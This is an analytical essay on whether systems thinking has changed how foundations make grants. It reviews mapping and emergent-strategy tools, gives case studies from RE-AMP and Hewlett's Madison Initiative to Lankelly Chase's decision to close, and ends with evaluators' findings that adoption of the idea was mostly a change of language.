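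The map doesn't show which choice is better, because its arrows show whether one thing raises or lowers another but not by how much. Suppose causes outside the map produce 100 incidents a term, principals suspend a boy after 40 percent of all incidents, and each suspension leads to one more incident the following term. Incidents would settle at about 167 a term, with 67 suspensions. A code that halved the share of incidents ending in suspension would reach the near star, with 125 incidents and 25 suspensions a term. Tutoring that halved the number of later incidents caused by each suspension would also bring incidents down to 125, but there would still be 50 suspensions, too many to reach the near star.

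But principals might get around the code by calling defiance something else. If the code reduced the share of incidents ending in suspension by only a tenth, suspensions would settle at about 56, and tutoring would be the better choice. The group would have drawn the same map in either case. (The arithmetic also leaves out the relief teachers get when a disruptive boy is at home. Including it would make the new code look somewhat worse, since more of those boys would stay in class.)

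Forrester used a computer to supply these sizes. A foundation may not need a full simulation, but it should at least estimate the strength of the two or three arrows that its choice depends on. The idea of applying his field to grantmaking predates the current fashion. *Leveraging Grant-Making* (Stroh and Zurcher, 2009) discussed aligning programs with the dynamics of complex systems.

How much people learn from working with such models is also uncertain. O'Neill, Keith and colleagues reviewed 32 studies from 2010 to 2024 and concluded that researchers rarely test directly whether a model improves people's reasoning and decisions. The studies fall into two largely separate traditions. Studies in which people built a model usually defined and measured learning differently from studies in which people experimented with a ready-made one. This makes it hard to say whether foundation staff gain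 more from drawing their own map than from using an expert's.

### Running experiments instead

Kania, Kramer and Russell (2014), two of whom later helped develop the six conditions, argued in *Strategic Philanthropy for a Complex World* that foundations should stop trying to predict outcomes and adopt an "emergent" model better suited to complex problems. One of their examples was a five-year, $42 million initiative that the Rockefeller Foundation began in 2008, so an emergent strategy need not mean small grants.

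The emergence tools are mostly routines for deciding what to do next. In Adaptive Action, developed by Glenda Eoyang and Royce Holladay, a group works through three questions. It describes the situation ("What?"), works out what the current patterns mean for the issue ("So what?"), and chooses an action ("Now what?"), then checks the action's effects. The Cynefin framework, associated with David Snowden, separates complicated problems from complex ones. People can analyze a complicated problem before they respond, but with a complex one they have to try something first and see how the system reacts.

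Humanity United, a foundation in the Omidyar Group with a grantmaking budget of about $20 million, shows how the two models can conflict. It works mainly on forced labor, human trafficking and peacebuilding. *Learning Amid Disruption* (Reichenbach, Lynn and Heeg, 2021) reports that the foundation had adopted a systems approach but still relied on theories of change, expected outcomes and indicators fixed in advance for each grant. When the pandemic began, grantees who had been trying to change institutions started delivering services to people in urgent need, and the planned outcomes mattered much less than whether the grantees were safe and able to adapt.

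The foundation changed the scope of some grants, extended or increased others, and turned some into general operating support. It also embraced emergent strategy, which it understood as holding a clear intention "lightly" and revising it as staff learned. Foresight exercises, in which staff imagine several possible futures instead of predicting one, became a more explicit part of strategy discussions. They had been optional since the end of 2019. Some program staff questioned whether the foundation should write its own account of how change happens or support the ones its partners believed in.

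These changes to grant terms were real, but it is hard to know how much the new model contributed to them. Reichenbach and colleagues were describing their own team's work, and many other funders loosened their grant terms at the same time. By June 2020, more than 700 US organizations had pledged to do so.

In January 2026, Russ Gaskin asked whether the two models that Lynn and Coffman describe are really two models or an evolution of the field. Humanity United's story fits either account. If the field is evolving, foundations that still predict outcomes are behind the times, but some of them are right to continue if the models suit different systems.

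I think the second view is more likely to be correct for campaigns with a known decision-maker and a scheduled vote, where a prediction is possible and useful.

 

A weakness of emergence is that a funder that makes no predictions can't be proven wrong, so it may keep paying for experiments that aren't working. Time limits help, and the funder could also write down before each experiment what would persuade it to stop. This requires much less prediction than a theory of change, but still gives the board something to check.

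Many people combine the models. The Center for Evaluation Innovation suggests that teams use a systems map to choose where to intervene and write hypotheses about the effects, while keeping as much freedom to experiment as possible. WWF's *The Art of Systems Change* includes causal-loop diagrams, scenario planning, and a group mindfulness practice in the same set of tools.

### Tools that leave the choice open

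The *Systems Grantmaking Resource Guide* (2016) is a catalog rather than a method. Grantmakers for Effective Organizations, a network of funders, created it with the Management Assistance Group, a nonprofit consultancy. According to the Packard Foundation's page on the guide, it gives an overview of the systems approach and mindset, followed by tools, frameworks and methods. *Grantmaking with Systems Thinking* (Dean, 2016), a short brief based on the guide, discusses whether a smaller funder with limited resources can use a systems approach, and emphasizes the grantmaker's mindset.

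Systems Grantmaking's *Systems Tools & Resources* (2020) page advises readers to start with what they want to achieve, then sorts the tools by format, by the question a funder has about the system, and by the stage of grantmaking. Sorting by question is the most useful, because a funder who wants to know who influences whom needs a different tool from one who wants to know what forces are at work. Sorting by format, for "visual" people or those who prefer stories, makes it easy for funders to choose a tool because they enjoy using it. Lynn and Coffman's advice to fit the model to the system helps correct for this.

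Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors approaches the choice from another direction, by asking how much change a funder wants. Grady, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Seeing, Facilitating, and Assessing Systems Change*, distinguish three types and illustrate them with waste:

- **Incremental change** improves performance within existing rules, as when a campaign picks up litter in a city.
- **Reform** revises the rules. The Ford Foundation supported environmental groups that helped write and promote new laws on waste disposal.
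- **Transformation** creates possibilities that people hadn't imagined. Small, idealistic nonprofits started recycling, which later became a huge for-profit industry.

Grady and colleagues consider all three legitimate and say each needs its own tactics and time horizon. But they call all three "systems change", including picking up litter, which leaves the causes of litter unchanged. A foundation could therefore relabel almost any program as incremental systems change without changing its grants.

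The typology is more useful for checking whether a funder's grants fit its ambitions. Participants in the workshops behind the report complained that most grants lasted two years or less and required quick results. One-year grants with fixed deliverables clearly don't suit a foundation that says it wants transformation. The types also suggest when a funder can expect applicants to predict the outcome. Reform campaigners can name the law they want, but the early recyclers could hardly have described the future industry in a grant application. A funder that wants transformation will probably have to follow something closer to the emergence model.

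The report also recommends a simple timeline exercise. One participant charted the growth of technology companies in the San Francisco Bay Area against housing laws and prices. One entry recorded 373,000 new jobs but permits for only 58,000 homes. The group could see this imbalance, which resembles Meadows's bathtub filling much faster than it drains, without drawing a loop diagram.

More recently, Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors has extended its advice from grants to investments. Its *Shifting Systems* page offers a primer, *Shifting Perspectives on Impact Investing*, for foundations and other investors who put social impact first. The primer describes six shifts in how to invest, with practical strategies and starting points for each, and gives examples from six organizations. This matters because a foundation usually keeps most of its money invested, and Grady and colleagues had already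 warned that those investments can reinforce the problems its grants address.

### Five models from the Skoll Centre

Most of these tools give funders advice, but the Skoll Centre for Social Entrepreneurship at Oxford tried to describe what funders do when they say they fund systems change. For *Unpacking Systems Change Philanthropy*, Savaget, Ventresca and colleagues (2022) collected documents from 31 funders, chosen to vary in size, age, location and cause. They also interviewed 41 leaders from a wider set of organizations about how funders allocate money and how their priorities had changed over two decades. They identified five models from this material.

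| Model | What the funder supports | Time to impact | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowering changemakers | Individuals with unusual drive and vision, often through fellowships | Medium | Neglects the context around the individual |
| Scaling up | Replication of interventions that already work | Short | May reach many people and leave the system unchanged |
| Coordinating actors | Links between scattered organizations and projects | Medium | Underestimates politics and resistance |
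| Experimenting and exploring | Many small trials of new products, practices or technologies | Medium, possibly long | Needs patience and tolerance for failure |
| Scaling deep | Change in institutions and power, through long work with local people | Long | Needs patience and considerable political skill |

The models are archetypes, and funders often combine them. Savaget and colleagues deliberately do not say which ones are real systems change, and they think the field needs all five. Some of their interviewees were more critical. One said that people are interested in systems "because they’re interested in scale", while another objected that scaling up a couple of innovations is not the same as reconfiguring a whole system.

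The definition in FSG's paper supports the objection, because giving more people access to a good product doesn't necessarily change the conditions that left them without it. Savaget and colleagues themselves say that empowering changemakers and scaling up build on well-developed earlier approaches. A foundation could follow either model and keep making the same grants as before.

We can't tell from the study how often that happens, because Savaget and colleagues don't report how many funders fit each model, and they illustrate the models largely with funders' descriptions of themselves. The Skoll Foundation, which they use as an example of scaling up, helped pay for the research, and its staff commented on it. The authors acknowledge that, apart from scaling deep, the models tend to favor social ventures and markets over political or institutional change.

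The typology also shows that Lynn and Coffman's distinction doesn't cover every approach. Its "experimenting and exploring" approach closely resembles their systems emergence model. But a funder that scales up a proven program fits neither of their models, because it predicts the program's results without looking for a leverage point. Lynn and Coffman allow for this, since they say only that their two models are the dominant ones among many.

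### Which tools come from Meadows?

Some of these tools descend from Meadows directly, some share only her background in system dynamics, and others have nothing to do with her.

| Tool | Relation to Meadows |
|---|---|
| Center for Evaluation Innovation's learning tool | Direct: adapts all twelve leverage points |
| Causal-loop mapping | Close: comes from system dynamics and looks for leverage points, but doesn't use her ranking |
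| *Systems Grantmaking Resource Guide* | A collection, with no single origin |
| Incremental change, reform and transformation | None: Grady and colleagues credit Glenn Page, an evaluation consultant |
| Adaptive Action and Cynefin | None: both come from work on complexity |
| The Skoll Centre's five models | None: the researchers derived them from documents and interviews |

The Center for Evaluation Innovation's *A Tool for Systems Change that Supports Learning in Foundations* is based directly on Meadows's twelve leverage points. It examines which of them a foundation uses to help its staff learn, and notes that many foundations rely on tools and training alone. It reverses her numbering, so that 12 is the strongest, and gives the flow of information as an example of the least powerful levers, although Meadows ranked information flows in the upper half.

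Other publications keep Meadows's vocabulary but not her full ranking. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors' *Reimagined Philanthropy* (2024) urges funders to put more resources into "paradigm shifts at the deepest level", which keeps the top of her list but drops most of the rest. Grady and colleagues define a leverage point as any part of a system that people can change and that might set off further changes. They praise the British foundation Wellcome for using "multiple leverage points" against epidemics, including vaccine development, research on medical ethics and studies of public attitudes. Their definition is so broad that almost any grant seems to qualify, though these may all be excellent ones. The St. Louis Fed's *Tools and Resources for Systems Thinkers* keeps more of the original meaning. In its definition, a small change must be able to produce a significant shift, and some points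 are more powerful than others.

Researchers still use the idea of leverage to organize the field. Gates and her co-authors (2025) reviewed work on evaluating systems change and found ten shared areas of leverage. Power and resources, both among FSG's six conditions, got the least attention.

People even disagree about which kind of funder Meadows supports. Lynn and Coffman trace systems dynamics, with its predictions, to her and Forrester. Savaget and colleagues found funders using the phrase "leverage points" when describing experimentation and exploration, to suggest that small trials might have large effects nobody could foresee. Both readings have some basis in her work. Her list came out of decades of computer modeling, but she offered it as an invitation to think more broadly and ranked a system's power to reorganize itself above its rules. So a foundation that says it is looking for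 leverage points may or may not expect to predict the effects of acting on them.

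## Has systems analysis changed what particular foundations fund?

Some foundations say that systems thinking changed their grants, and their records allow a rough check. For each one, I ask what it funded before, what its staff learned from the analysis, which grants it started, stopped or enlarged, and whether it would have made the same grants anyway, after an ordinary planning meeting or on the advice of a well-informed grantee.

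The last question is the hardest, because none of these foundations had a comparison group. Dates help a little, since a systems map can't have shaped a strategy the board had already approved, although it may change later grants. If the map came first, it could have shaped the strategy, but the participants may already have known what they wanted. Most of the accounts also come from the funders, their consultants or, in one case, the company that sells the mapping software, all of whom have some reason to credit the analysis.

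### RE-AMP, where the map came first

The Garfield Foundation is a small US foundation that started work in 2001. According to a case study from the Rockefeller Foundation, its staff and trustees were reviewing their environmental grants when they noticed that nonprofits with the same goal were pursuing solutions that didn't fit together, and that funders working on the same issue were paying for very different approaches. In 2003 the executive director, Jennie Curtis, proposed trying systems thinking on at least one stubborn problem, according to her biography on the website of CLEAN, a climate education network (2022).

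So Garfield chose the method before it chose the problem. It then looked for a region where existing efforts were failing and people wanted something new, and settled on electricity in the Midwest. Seven other funders and twelve nonprofits from six states agreed to take part. Curtis asked the funders for their time and experience rather than money, and for a willingness to move some of their grants if they learned something that justified it. Garfield committed $2.5 million over five years.

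The group spent the first year in meetings run by consultants. It built a detailed map around the question of how the region could cut greenhouse gas emissions from electricity by 80 percent by 2030. It concluded that four things had to happen at the same time. Utilities had to stop building new coal plants and close existing ones, renewable power had to become a realistic alternative, and the region had to use energy more efficiently.

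A simplified example shows why the four belong together. Suppose 100 identical coal plants cause all of the region's emissions, and only 20 can be running in 2030 if the region is to meet its goal. If utilities open 10 new coal plants built to run for 40 years, those will take up half of the 20, leaving room for only 10 of the old ones. If new wind farms only meet growing demand, no coal plant closes. But utilities can't close many plants unless new supply or lower demand makes up for the lost power.

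The participants called these four interventions leverage points and formed a working group for each. But the term seems a poor fit for interventions that all have to happen together, and a small foundation can't work on all four. The network therefore divided the work among many funders and nonprofits. The funders committed another $2 million to start on closing coal plants, and the RE-AMP network grew from there.

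The year of analysis probably changed what the funders paid for. Curtis's biography describes the chosen project as "advancing renewable energy in the Midwest", yet the first joint money went to work against coal. If the biography is accurate about the starting point, the group moved from promoting renewable energy to phasing out coal, which meant funding different organizations. But the Rockefeller Foundation describes the starting point more broadly, as reforming electricity generation. It also doesn't list what the seven funders supported before or what they gave up, so the $2 million may have been new money or money from other climate grants.

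They might have made the same grants without the map. An environmental lawyer fighting one proposed coal plant would hardly need a diagram to think of fighting the others. Getting eight funders and twelve nonprofits to agree on that was harder. One founding member recalled that they were "sick of losing on this issue" and thought a better game plan might help.

Either the map or the meetings may have produced that agreement. Garfield deliberately tested two ideas at once, that complex problems need systems thinking and that funders and nonprofits need to align their work. Twenty people who spend a year in well-run meetings will probably coordinate better with or without a map. To separate the two effects, someone would have had to run the same meetings in another region without one. It is fair to conclude that the map and meetings together changed the grants.

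The combination also took a lot of time and money. Curtis spent about a quarter of her time on the network, and a consultant, Rick Reed, worked on it full-time. Garfield's $2.5 million was more than the first joint commitment to coal, although some of it may have gone into grants.

RE-AMP also changed who made the decisions. Foundations elected only four of the thirteen members of its steering committee. Some funders paid into a pooled fund, which reached $2.5 million in 2014, and decided with the committee how to spend it. A policy director at Clean Wisconsin, a member organization, said this made it easier for environmental groups to know what funders would support. By then the network had more than 165 member organizations in eight states.

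RE-AMP began with a year of systems analysis but later moved back toward the kind of grant that systems-change funders usually criticize. *Better Know a Network*, a profile by NNSI, a Northwestern University group that studies nonprofit networks, describes how RE-AMP had come to seem like a funder of short-term advocacy projects. These projects fitted its mission, but it couldn't sustain them and had trouble managing so many.

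RE-AMP responded by setting up "state tables", groups that plan strategy and build organizations within one state, with money from the network and from outside. In 2018 it also replaced its electricity goal with a broader one of equitably eliminating greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. It began to treat climate change as a social and political problem as well as a technical one. Nonprofit leaders told NNSI that this shift happened mainly because the network had grown and become more diverse. NNSI also credits RE-AMP's practice of updating its systems analysis. At the time of the profile, around 2021, the network had just over 130 members.

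The Rockefeller Foundation says RE-AMP helped defeat many proposed coal plants and close others. The Environmental Law & Policy Center, a Midwestern advocacy group, surveyed 160 coal plants in the region and found that 48 had fully retired since 2016. It doesn't attribute the closures to RE-AMP, and cheap natural gas also made many old plants uneconomic in these years, so a funder can't infer from the closures how much the network's grants achieved.

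### The Madison Initiative, where the strategy came first

The Hewlett Foundation's work on the US Congress involved far more money. In 2014 it launched the Madison Initiative, a three-year, $50 million effort to help Congress do basic tasks such as passing annual spending bills. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Hewlett Bets $50-Million to Make Congress Work More Effectively* reported that some liberal groups accused Hewlett of abandoning its core values. Daniel Stid, the initiative's leader, expected to fund genuinely conservative organizations alongside liberal ones. This was a new program with some unfamiliar grantees, so Hewlett wasn't just relabeling old grants.

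But the idea didn't come from a systems map. Larry Kramer, Hewlett's president since 2012, had been aiming at something like it for many years, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Madisonian, and Not Going to Take It Any More!* (2015). The board approved the first phase in March 2014, more than a year before the public version of the causal map, Hewlett Foundation's *The Madison Initiative* (2015), which is dated June 8, 2015. The staff may have had earlier drafts, but Kramer's long-standing interest and the board's willingness to fund it are enough to explain the launch.

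The staff did draw a different kind of map before the board's decision. They joined seven other foundations and the Foundation Center, which collects data on grants, to sort democracy work into four categories and 18 subcategories. The Hewlett Foundation could then see which funders supported which organizations, and with how much. This map has no feedback loops and doesn't explain why Congress is gridlocked, but a funder entering a new field can use one like it to find gaps and avoid paying for work that others already support. It may have influenced the first grants more than the causal map did.

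Hewlett used the causal map mainly to check its choices. It had adopted a "spread-bet" strategy, backing many approaches at once because nobody knew which would work. According to the software company Kumu, the staff used the map to "pressure test" this strategy by checking whether the grants matched the forces that seemed to drive dysfunction in Congress. Kumu's *The Madison Initiative* lists questions the map raised, such as whether Hewlett was working on parts of the system that other people thought could change. Any of these questions could have led the staff to drop a grant, but Kumu gives no example of one they dropped, although as the maker of the software it would have had good reason to mention one.

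A better-documented change followed an ordinary evaluation. Hewlett hired outside evaluators to examine its 2014-2018 grants on the "power of the purse", Congress's control over federal spending. According to the Hewlett Foundation's *Power of the Purse Portfolio, 2014-2018*, the evaluators reviewed documents and interviewed 54 people: 22 grantees, 17 peers, 13 members of Congress and congressional staff, and two of Hewlett's own staff. They also sent a short survey to 21 grantees, and ten answered.

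Hewlett's response names a specific shift. It would keep funding groups across the political spectrum but would put less emphasis on generating new ideas about the budget process and more on helping existing ideas gain traction. That is a real change in what a grant pays for. Hewlett Foundation's *What an independent evaluation tells us about strengthening the Congressional budget process* presents it as the next step after the evaluation, and nobody needs a systems framework to ask grantees and congressional staff what is missing. (The survey's response rate was low, and grantees have an interest in the portfolio continuing, but Hewlett's staff had those problems with the map too, if they asked the same people to help draw it.)

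Events outside the foundation also prompted a review. In June 2017 the team sent its partners a memo, the Hewlett Foundation's *Update on the Madison Initiative in the Wake of the 2016 Election* (2017), which described the initiative's original purpose as exploring whether philanthropy could help with polarization, partisanship and legislative gridlock. Hewlett's commitment kept growing. The board authorized about $20 million a year until 2021, for a total of $150 million, according to a Hewlett strategy paper. In April 2020 Hewlett made the initiative a long-term program at $22 million a year, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Hewlett Commits $22 Million a Year to Strengthen Democracy* (2020).

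Stid later became more doubtful. He told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that nationally focused democracy philanthropy, as Hewlett's had been, had "kind of run out of a head of steam", and he praised newer efforts that work through local communities. If he is right, the initiative's most important choice was which level of government to focus on, and it made that choice before anyone published a map of Congress.

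### Democracy Fund's maps

Democracy Fund, a US foundation created by Pierre Omidyar, makes a stronger claim for its maps. Its *Systems Map* says that the foundation draws them with a broad set of stakeholders, then uses them to design and later assess its grantmaking strategies. One map covers how digital tools have changed public debate, and how five companies (Facebook, Twitter, Google, Microsoft and Apple) came to govern much of the flow of news. On this account the maps precede the grants, as at RE-AMP, but only RE-AMP's account includes a date, a list of participants and a first sum of money, so readers can trace the decision from the meetings to the grants.

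Local news is the clearest place to look for an effect. Democracy Fund says it has put more than $15.75 million into local news "ecosystems" since 2016. The term covers all the outlets and people that supply a community with information, so instead of funding one newspaper, a funder might support a service that several small newsrooms share. This is recognizably a systems approach, but someone who cares about local news could arrive at shared services without systems analysis, by noticing that small newsrooms can't each afford a lawyer.

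Democracy Fund later revised the model it uses to study these ecosystems. The new version is a cycle that links a community's information needs and trust in the media to its news providers, then to measures of democratic life, and back to the community's needs. The fund says the model includes data on how hard it is to vote in each state and how many residents have recently contacted a public official. These figures could help staff choose between two places, but they don't show how much a grant to a newsroom would raise turnout or contact with officials. The fund hopes to learn that from the research, and its staff plan to combine the data with closer study of particular communities.

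In 2023 the fund also committed $4.75 million over three years to several local news areas under a new Equitable Journalism strategy, according to *Posts in Journalism and Media*. The fund's stated vision is now an "inclusive multiracial democracy". The new strategy seems to have changed which places and newsrooms got money, but the reason for the change is unclear. The maps may have led staff to the new strategy, for example by showing which communities local news had neglected. However, many American foundations gave more weight to race after the protests of 2020, including foundations that had never drawn a systems map.

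### New grant terms without a map

The Stuart Foundation in San Francisco, which funds education in California, trained its staff before it changed its grants. When Jonathan Raymond became president in 2014, he thought he and his colleagues lacked the skills for the systems change they were advocating. They spent six months learning to think systemically, with outside help, and later had regular retreats and coaching. In 2016 the foundation became the lead funder of a Systems Leadership Institute, which trains school superintendents, state officials and nonprofit managers to work together. About 90 percent of the foundation's partners and grantees attended at least one of the first four sessions, according to Raymond's account in the paper by Kania and colleagues.

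The institute was a new grant, and systems thinking clearly led to it, since the grant paid for teaching systems thinking. But we can't learn much from it about whether the method helps a foundation make better choices elsewhere. The 90 percent figure is hard to interpret because grantees may find it difficult to decline their funder's invitation. The paper also isn't a neutral source, since it cites a 2015 article for the idea of a systems leader that two of its own authors, Senge and Kania, helped write.

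Stuart joined the state's teachers' union and associations of school boards and administrators to improve relations between unions and managers in over 100 school districts. Raymond describes much of this as work on the mental models that both sides bring to the bargaining table. But according to a footnote, the inspiration was research by Saul Rubinstein, who had found that students do better in districts where the adults collaborate. A program officer who read his study could have proposed the same grant without any training in systems analysis.

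Stuart emphasizes relationships because grantees complained in a survey that the foundation didn't know its partners well. The staff then worked on listening and trust. Systems training may have made them take the complaint more seriously. Raymond gives no sums and names no grants that the foundation stopped, so we can't tell how much of the budget moved.

Co-Impact changed the size and length of grants, which is easier to check. It pools money from nearly 50 philanthropists and foundations in 17 countries to fund work on health, education and economic opportunity in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Its founder, Olivia Leland, interviewed more than 250 philanthropists and leaders of social change organizations from 2014 to 2017, before she launched it. *A Model for Promoting Systems-Change Philanthropy by Leveraging Networks*, which she wrote with Bastante de Unverhau, another Co-Impact leader,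 reports what she learned. Most grants were small and restricted and lasted one or two years, and leaders of organizations typically spent at least 30 percent of their time raising money and meeting donors' requirements.

Co-Impact therefore offers grants of up to $25 million for up to five years. A major grant usually includes up to $500,000 for strengthening the organization. Applicants describe long-term goals, specific outcomes and periodic milestones instead of submitting a detailed plan and budget, and Co-Impact encourages a single report for all of an organization's funders. These terms let a group that has relied on one-year grants hire people for a campaign that may take four years and spend less time writing proposals.

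Co-Impact has no earlier record to compare this with, so its effect has to be judged against what its donors would otherwise have done with the money. The day before the launch, a prominent US philanthropist told Leland that nobody would want to give to a pooled fund. Donors have since committed hundreds of millions of dollars across two funds. At least some of them gave up control they would otherwise have kept, though Leland and Bastante de Unverhau don't say how much of the money would have gone to similar organizations anyway.

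The analysis behind Co-Impact was mostly about philanthropy, and much of it does not depend on systems theory. A donor could also give a good charity $5 million a year and ask for fewer reports simply because they trust it. Systems thinking is more evident in how Co-Impact chooses where to intervene. It tells its partners to concentrate on a few key levers, "such as policy, laws, mandates, system financial resources", as well as incentives. Most of these are on the explicit level of FSG's triangle, where FSG thinks changes seldom last by themselves. Co-Impact does add work on power and coalitions, but it and FSG, two of the most prominent advocates of systems change, would apparently tell a funder to start in different places.

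### Lankelly Chase, which decided to close

Lankelly Chase, a British foundation, went further than any of these when it announced in July 2023 that it would give away all its assets and close within five years. It had been giving about £13 million a year, according to TFN's *Leading foundation closes itself after saying it is part of the problem*. Civil Society's *60-year-old foundation to close and redistribute over £100m in assets* (2023) reports that its unrestricted funds fell from £144 million in March 2022 to about £122 million a year later.

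Lankelly Chase had taken systems change seriously for years. Its director of systems change, Alice Evans, wrote the foreword to *Systems Change*, a guide for charities and funders. The guide concludes that the approach is less novel than some people claim but still valuable, and it warns against relying too much on leadership from the top. Lankelly Chase also let local "coordination teams" decide on some of its grants. Its work was already unusual before it decided to close, so the decision wasn't a sudden shift from funding ordinary services.

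The trustees explain the decision in the LankellyChase Foundation's *Annual report and financial statements for the year ended 31 March 2025* (2025). They say they found they couldn't shift power to others while the foundation's own decisions remained at the center. They add that most of the £90 billion held by the 300 largest UK foundations is invested in ways that make climate change worse, and that the people who decide on grants are often far from the work. In a public statement, Lankelly Chase went further and called traditional philanthropy "entangled with Colonial Capitalism". *Closing a foundation* (2023), an explainer from the charity consultancy NPC, summarized the reasoning as the discovery that a foundation may itself be the biggest obstacle to its goals.

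The foundation's accounts show that it closed all its existing programs and phased out the jobs linked to them. Since the announcement it has awarded nearly £20 million in additional grants so that the programs could end responsibly. In the year to March 2025 it made 45 grants worth £6.3 million in total. About a quarter of that went to a stewarding group in Greater Manchester. Many of the other grants were final payments for core costs to organizations that depended on the foundation, including £150,000 for the Racial Justice Network and £60,000 for the London Renters Union. Another £30,000 went to Collective Change Lab, which Kania founded after he left FSG.

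So far, though, the decision to give everything away has reduced spending on programs, from £13.2 million in 2023–24 to £6.5 million in 2024–25. The trustees had budgeted about £25.6 million for programs and running costs together in 2024–25, but spent only £9.0 million. They blame the gap partly on delays in designing a new structure and on uncertainty about when they could release money for the Baobab Foundation, a racial justice funder they had promised £8 million. In March 2025 the foundation still had £106.9 million. To distribute this by its planned closure in March 2028, it would have to spend almost £36 million a year, nearly four times what it spent in 2024–25.

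Decision-making power has also shifted slowly. When the foundation closed its programs, it dissolved the staff teams that had made most of the grants, and the board took back those decisions. Only the local teams kept the power to make their own. The foundation wanted to give up control, but for a time its trustees controlled more of the grants. This may have been unavoidable while the foundation wound down.

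It is also not obvious that the foundation had to close. Its local teams were already allocating millions of pounds, and RE-AMP had let nonprofits help decide how to spend a pooled fund while the foundations behind it stayed open. A serious objection is that funders can leave such an arrangement whenever they like, and grantees who know this will be careful about disagreeing with them. Closing permanently removes the threat of the foundation leaving, but it also removes a funder willing to pay the core costs of a renters' union, and whoever holds the money next will still have to decide who gets it.

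Trustees with the same political views might have closed Lankelly Chase without any systems framework. Other foundations have spent all their money for different reasons, such as a founder's wish to see it used in his lifetime. But the trustees say they reached their conclusion by trying and failing to share power, and their systems work gave them a reason to try. That work probably contributed more to the closure than systems analysis did to Hewlett's decision to work on Congress, where the president already had the idea.

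The choice was perhaps less drastic than the headlines suggested. The foundation had £130 million, according to most of the 2023 coverage. If it had spent £13 million a year on grants and about £2.5 million a year on running costs, and its investments had earned 5 percent a year, the money would have run out in about 11 years. On those assumptions, the trustees brought that date forward by about six years.

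By the end of 2025, the foundation had sold its shares and moved most of its endowment into highly rated bonds that mature in time for the payments. The trustees had decided when to pay out the money, but had not yet decided who would control how it is spent once the foundation is replaced. The foundation has begun research with people close to the communities it wants to serve, to find ways for them to control the money themselves, and promised a public update in April 2026.

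## Did funders in general change their practice or mainly their language?

We can't infer how funders in general behave from a few well-documented foundations, because a foundation that publishes its systems map probably takes the idea more seriously than most. To answer the wider question, we need a way to measure relabeling across many grants.

### How to measure relabeling

Suppose a foundation makes 100 grants of equal size each year. Its staff label 20 as systems change in 2016 and 65 in 2024. Researchers take the 200 grants from those two years, remove the dates and labels, shuffle them, and ask coders to decide which ones aim to change the conditions that hold a problem in place. The coders choose 20 from 2016 and 26 from 2024. The share the foundation labeled as systems change rose by 45 percentage points, but the share the coders chose rose by only 6, so the other 39 points are relabeling.

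Hiding the dates matters because a coder who knows a grant came after the new strategy may expect to see systems change in it. Coders also need each grant's budget and list of activities, since program officers write summaries in whatever vocabulary the foundation currently favors.

Relabeling can correct an earlier undercount rather than exaggerate. If the coders had found 60 systems-change grants in 2016 and 66 in 2024, the new labels would be about right and the old ones would have undercounted such grants. The foundation might have supported tenants' unions and lawsuits for years without using the term. Relabeling would still explain 39 of the 45 points, but most of it would be a late correction of the old labels.

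Sorting grants by aim also misses changes in their terms. If a foundation replaces a one-year project grant to a parents' group with five years of general operating support, it has changed its practice, but coders would put both grants in the same category. Researchers should therefore also record how long each grant lasts, whether it is restricted, and whether the recipient is new.

The three main accounts of the field discussed below don't include a test like this. They report what people said when asked what funders were doing, and they don't classify the grants.

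### What foundation heads said

Mark Kramer, who co-founded FSG and co-wrote its six-conditions paper, interviewed the heads of nearly two dozen leading US foundations around 2016. He described the results in Stanford Social Innovation Review early in Donald Trump's first term. The CEOs repeatedly named systems change as their approach to large-scale impact, but each emphasized different parts of it, and Kramer found no common model or framework.

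Kramer did find five practices that many of the CEOs mentioned. They worked with companies and government agencies as well as nonprofits, built coalitions across sectors, tried to change public narratives, gave people with direct experience of a problem more say in the solution, and reorganized their own foundations. Kramer concedes that none of these practices was new to philanthropy. The CEOs said they were using them in new ways, but this is hard to check from interviews, because a foundation that has brought mayors and business leaders together for 20 years may sincerely believe that it now does so differently, whether or not it does.

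Kramer reports that systems-change foundations stopped testing small programs to expand later and instead dealt with the whole system from the start. Darren Walker, then president of the Ford Foundation, called it a "very quaint idea" that government would adopt any program that did well in a randomized trial. This claim would be easier to check than the foundations' others. If they acted on this view, their grant lists should show fewer pilot programs after the change, but Kramer doesn't count the pilots.

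Some of the changes inside the foundations were concrete. The Community Foundation for Greater Buffalo had no program areas and gave each employee a portfolio of work for the year. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation set aside money outside its program budgets for projects that spanned more than one program. Such a reserve can change grants, because a health officer can now support a housing project without taking the money from the health budget.

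Kramer's article collects prominent foundations' descriptions of themselves, and he quotes none of their grantees. One of the CEOs, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who then ran the Gates Foundation, thought there was little clarity about what works best in systems change and feared that funders would become less accountable for results.

### What the Shifting Systems Initiative's evaluators found

*Evaluation of the Shifting Systems Initiative* (Arranz, Beer and colleagues, 2023) drew on a wider range of people than the earlier study, and they were more skeptical. The initiative began in 2016 to persuade funders to collaborate more and to make longer, more adaptable grants. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors runs it, with money mainly from the Skoll, Porticus, Ford and Chandler foundations. The evaluation examined how far philanthropy had taken up systems change and what the initiative had contributed.

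Over seven months, the evaluators conducted 37 interviews, led discussions with past workshop participants from Brazil, China, Colombia, India and Kenya, and hosted a roundtable of four people critical of philanthropy's use of power. They spoke with 84 people in all, and held workshops with the initiative's team to interpret what they heard. They also used a literature review by Sarah Gemski and a web crawl by Steve Waddell that mapped the links between organizations' websites.

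By 2021 the initiative had reached more than 400 philanthropic funders, but fewer than 10 percent of the funder staff who came to its events attended more than one. Arranz and colleagues think that a single event can spark interest but doesn't sustain deeper change. This seems right, because a program officer can learn enough vocabulary in an afternoon to rewrite a strategy document but may need several years to persuade a board to approve five-year grants. Waddell found from the web crawl that the initiative and its backers formed a moderately connected network online, but a link between two websites doesn't show that either organization changed its grants.

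The people consulted generally saw far more talk about systems change than change in practice. Several interviewees said that many foundations had adopted the language without understanding what it meant for their work or changing how they funded. One foundation employee said that funders had "picked up the lingo" but didn't know how to apply it day to day.

Participants' accounts varied by country. Those from India said that systems change had become more accepted as an idea but had little effect on how foundations fund. In China, some organizations had improved their reporting, but many funders still thought they shouldn't pay for operating costs. Participants from Colombia described more change. They said more foundations were planning around systems instead of separate projects, although many international agencies still made short grants and judged them against the original targets.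 Kenyan participants saw signs of longer and more flexible grants, but little core funding.

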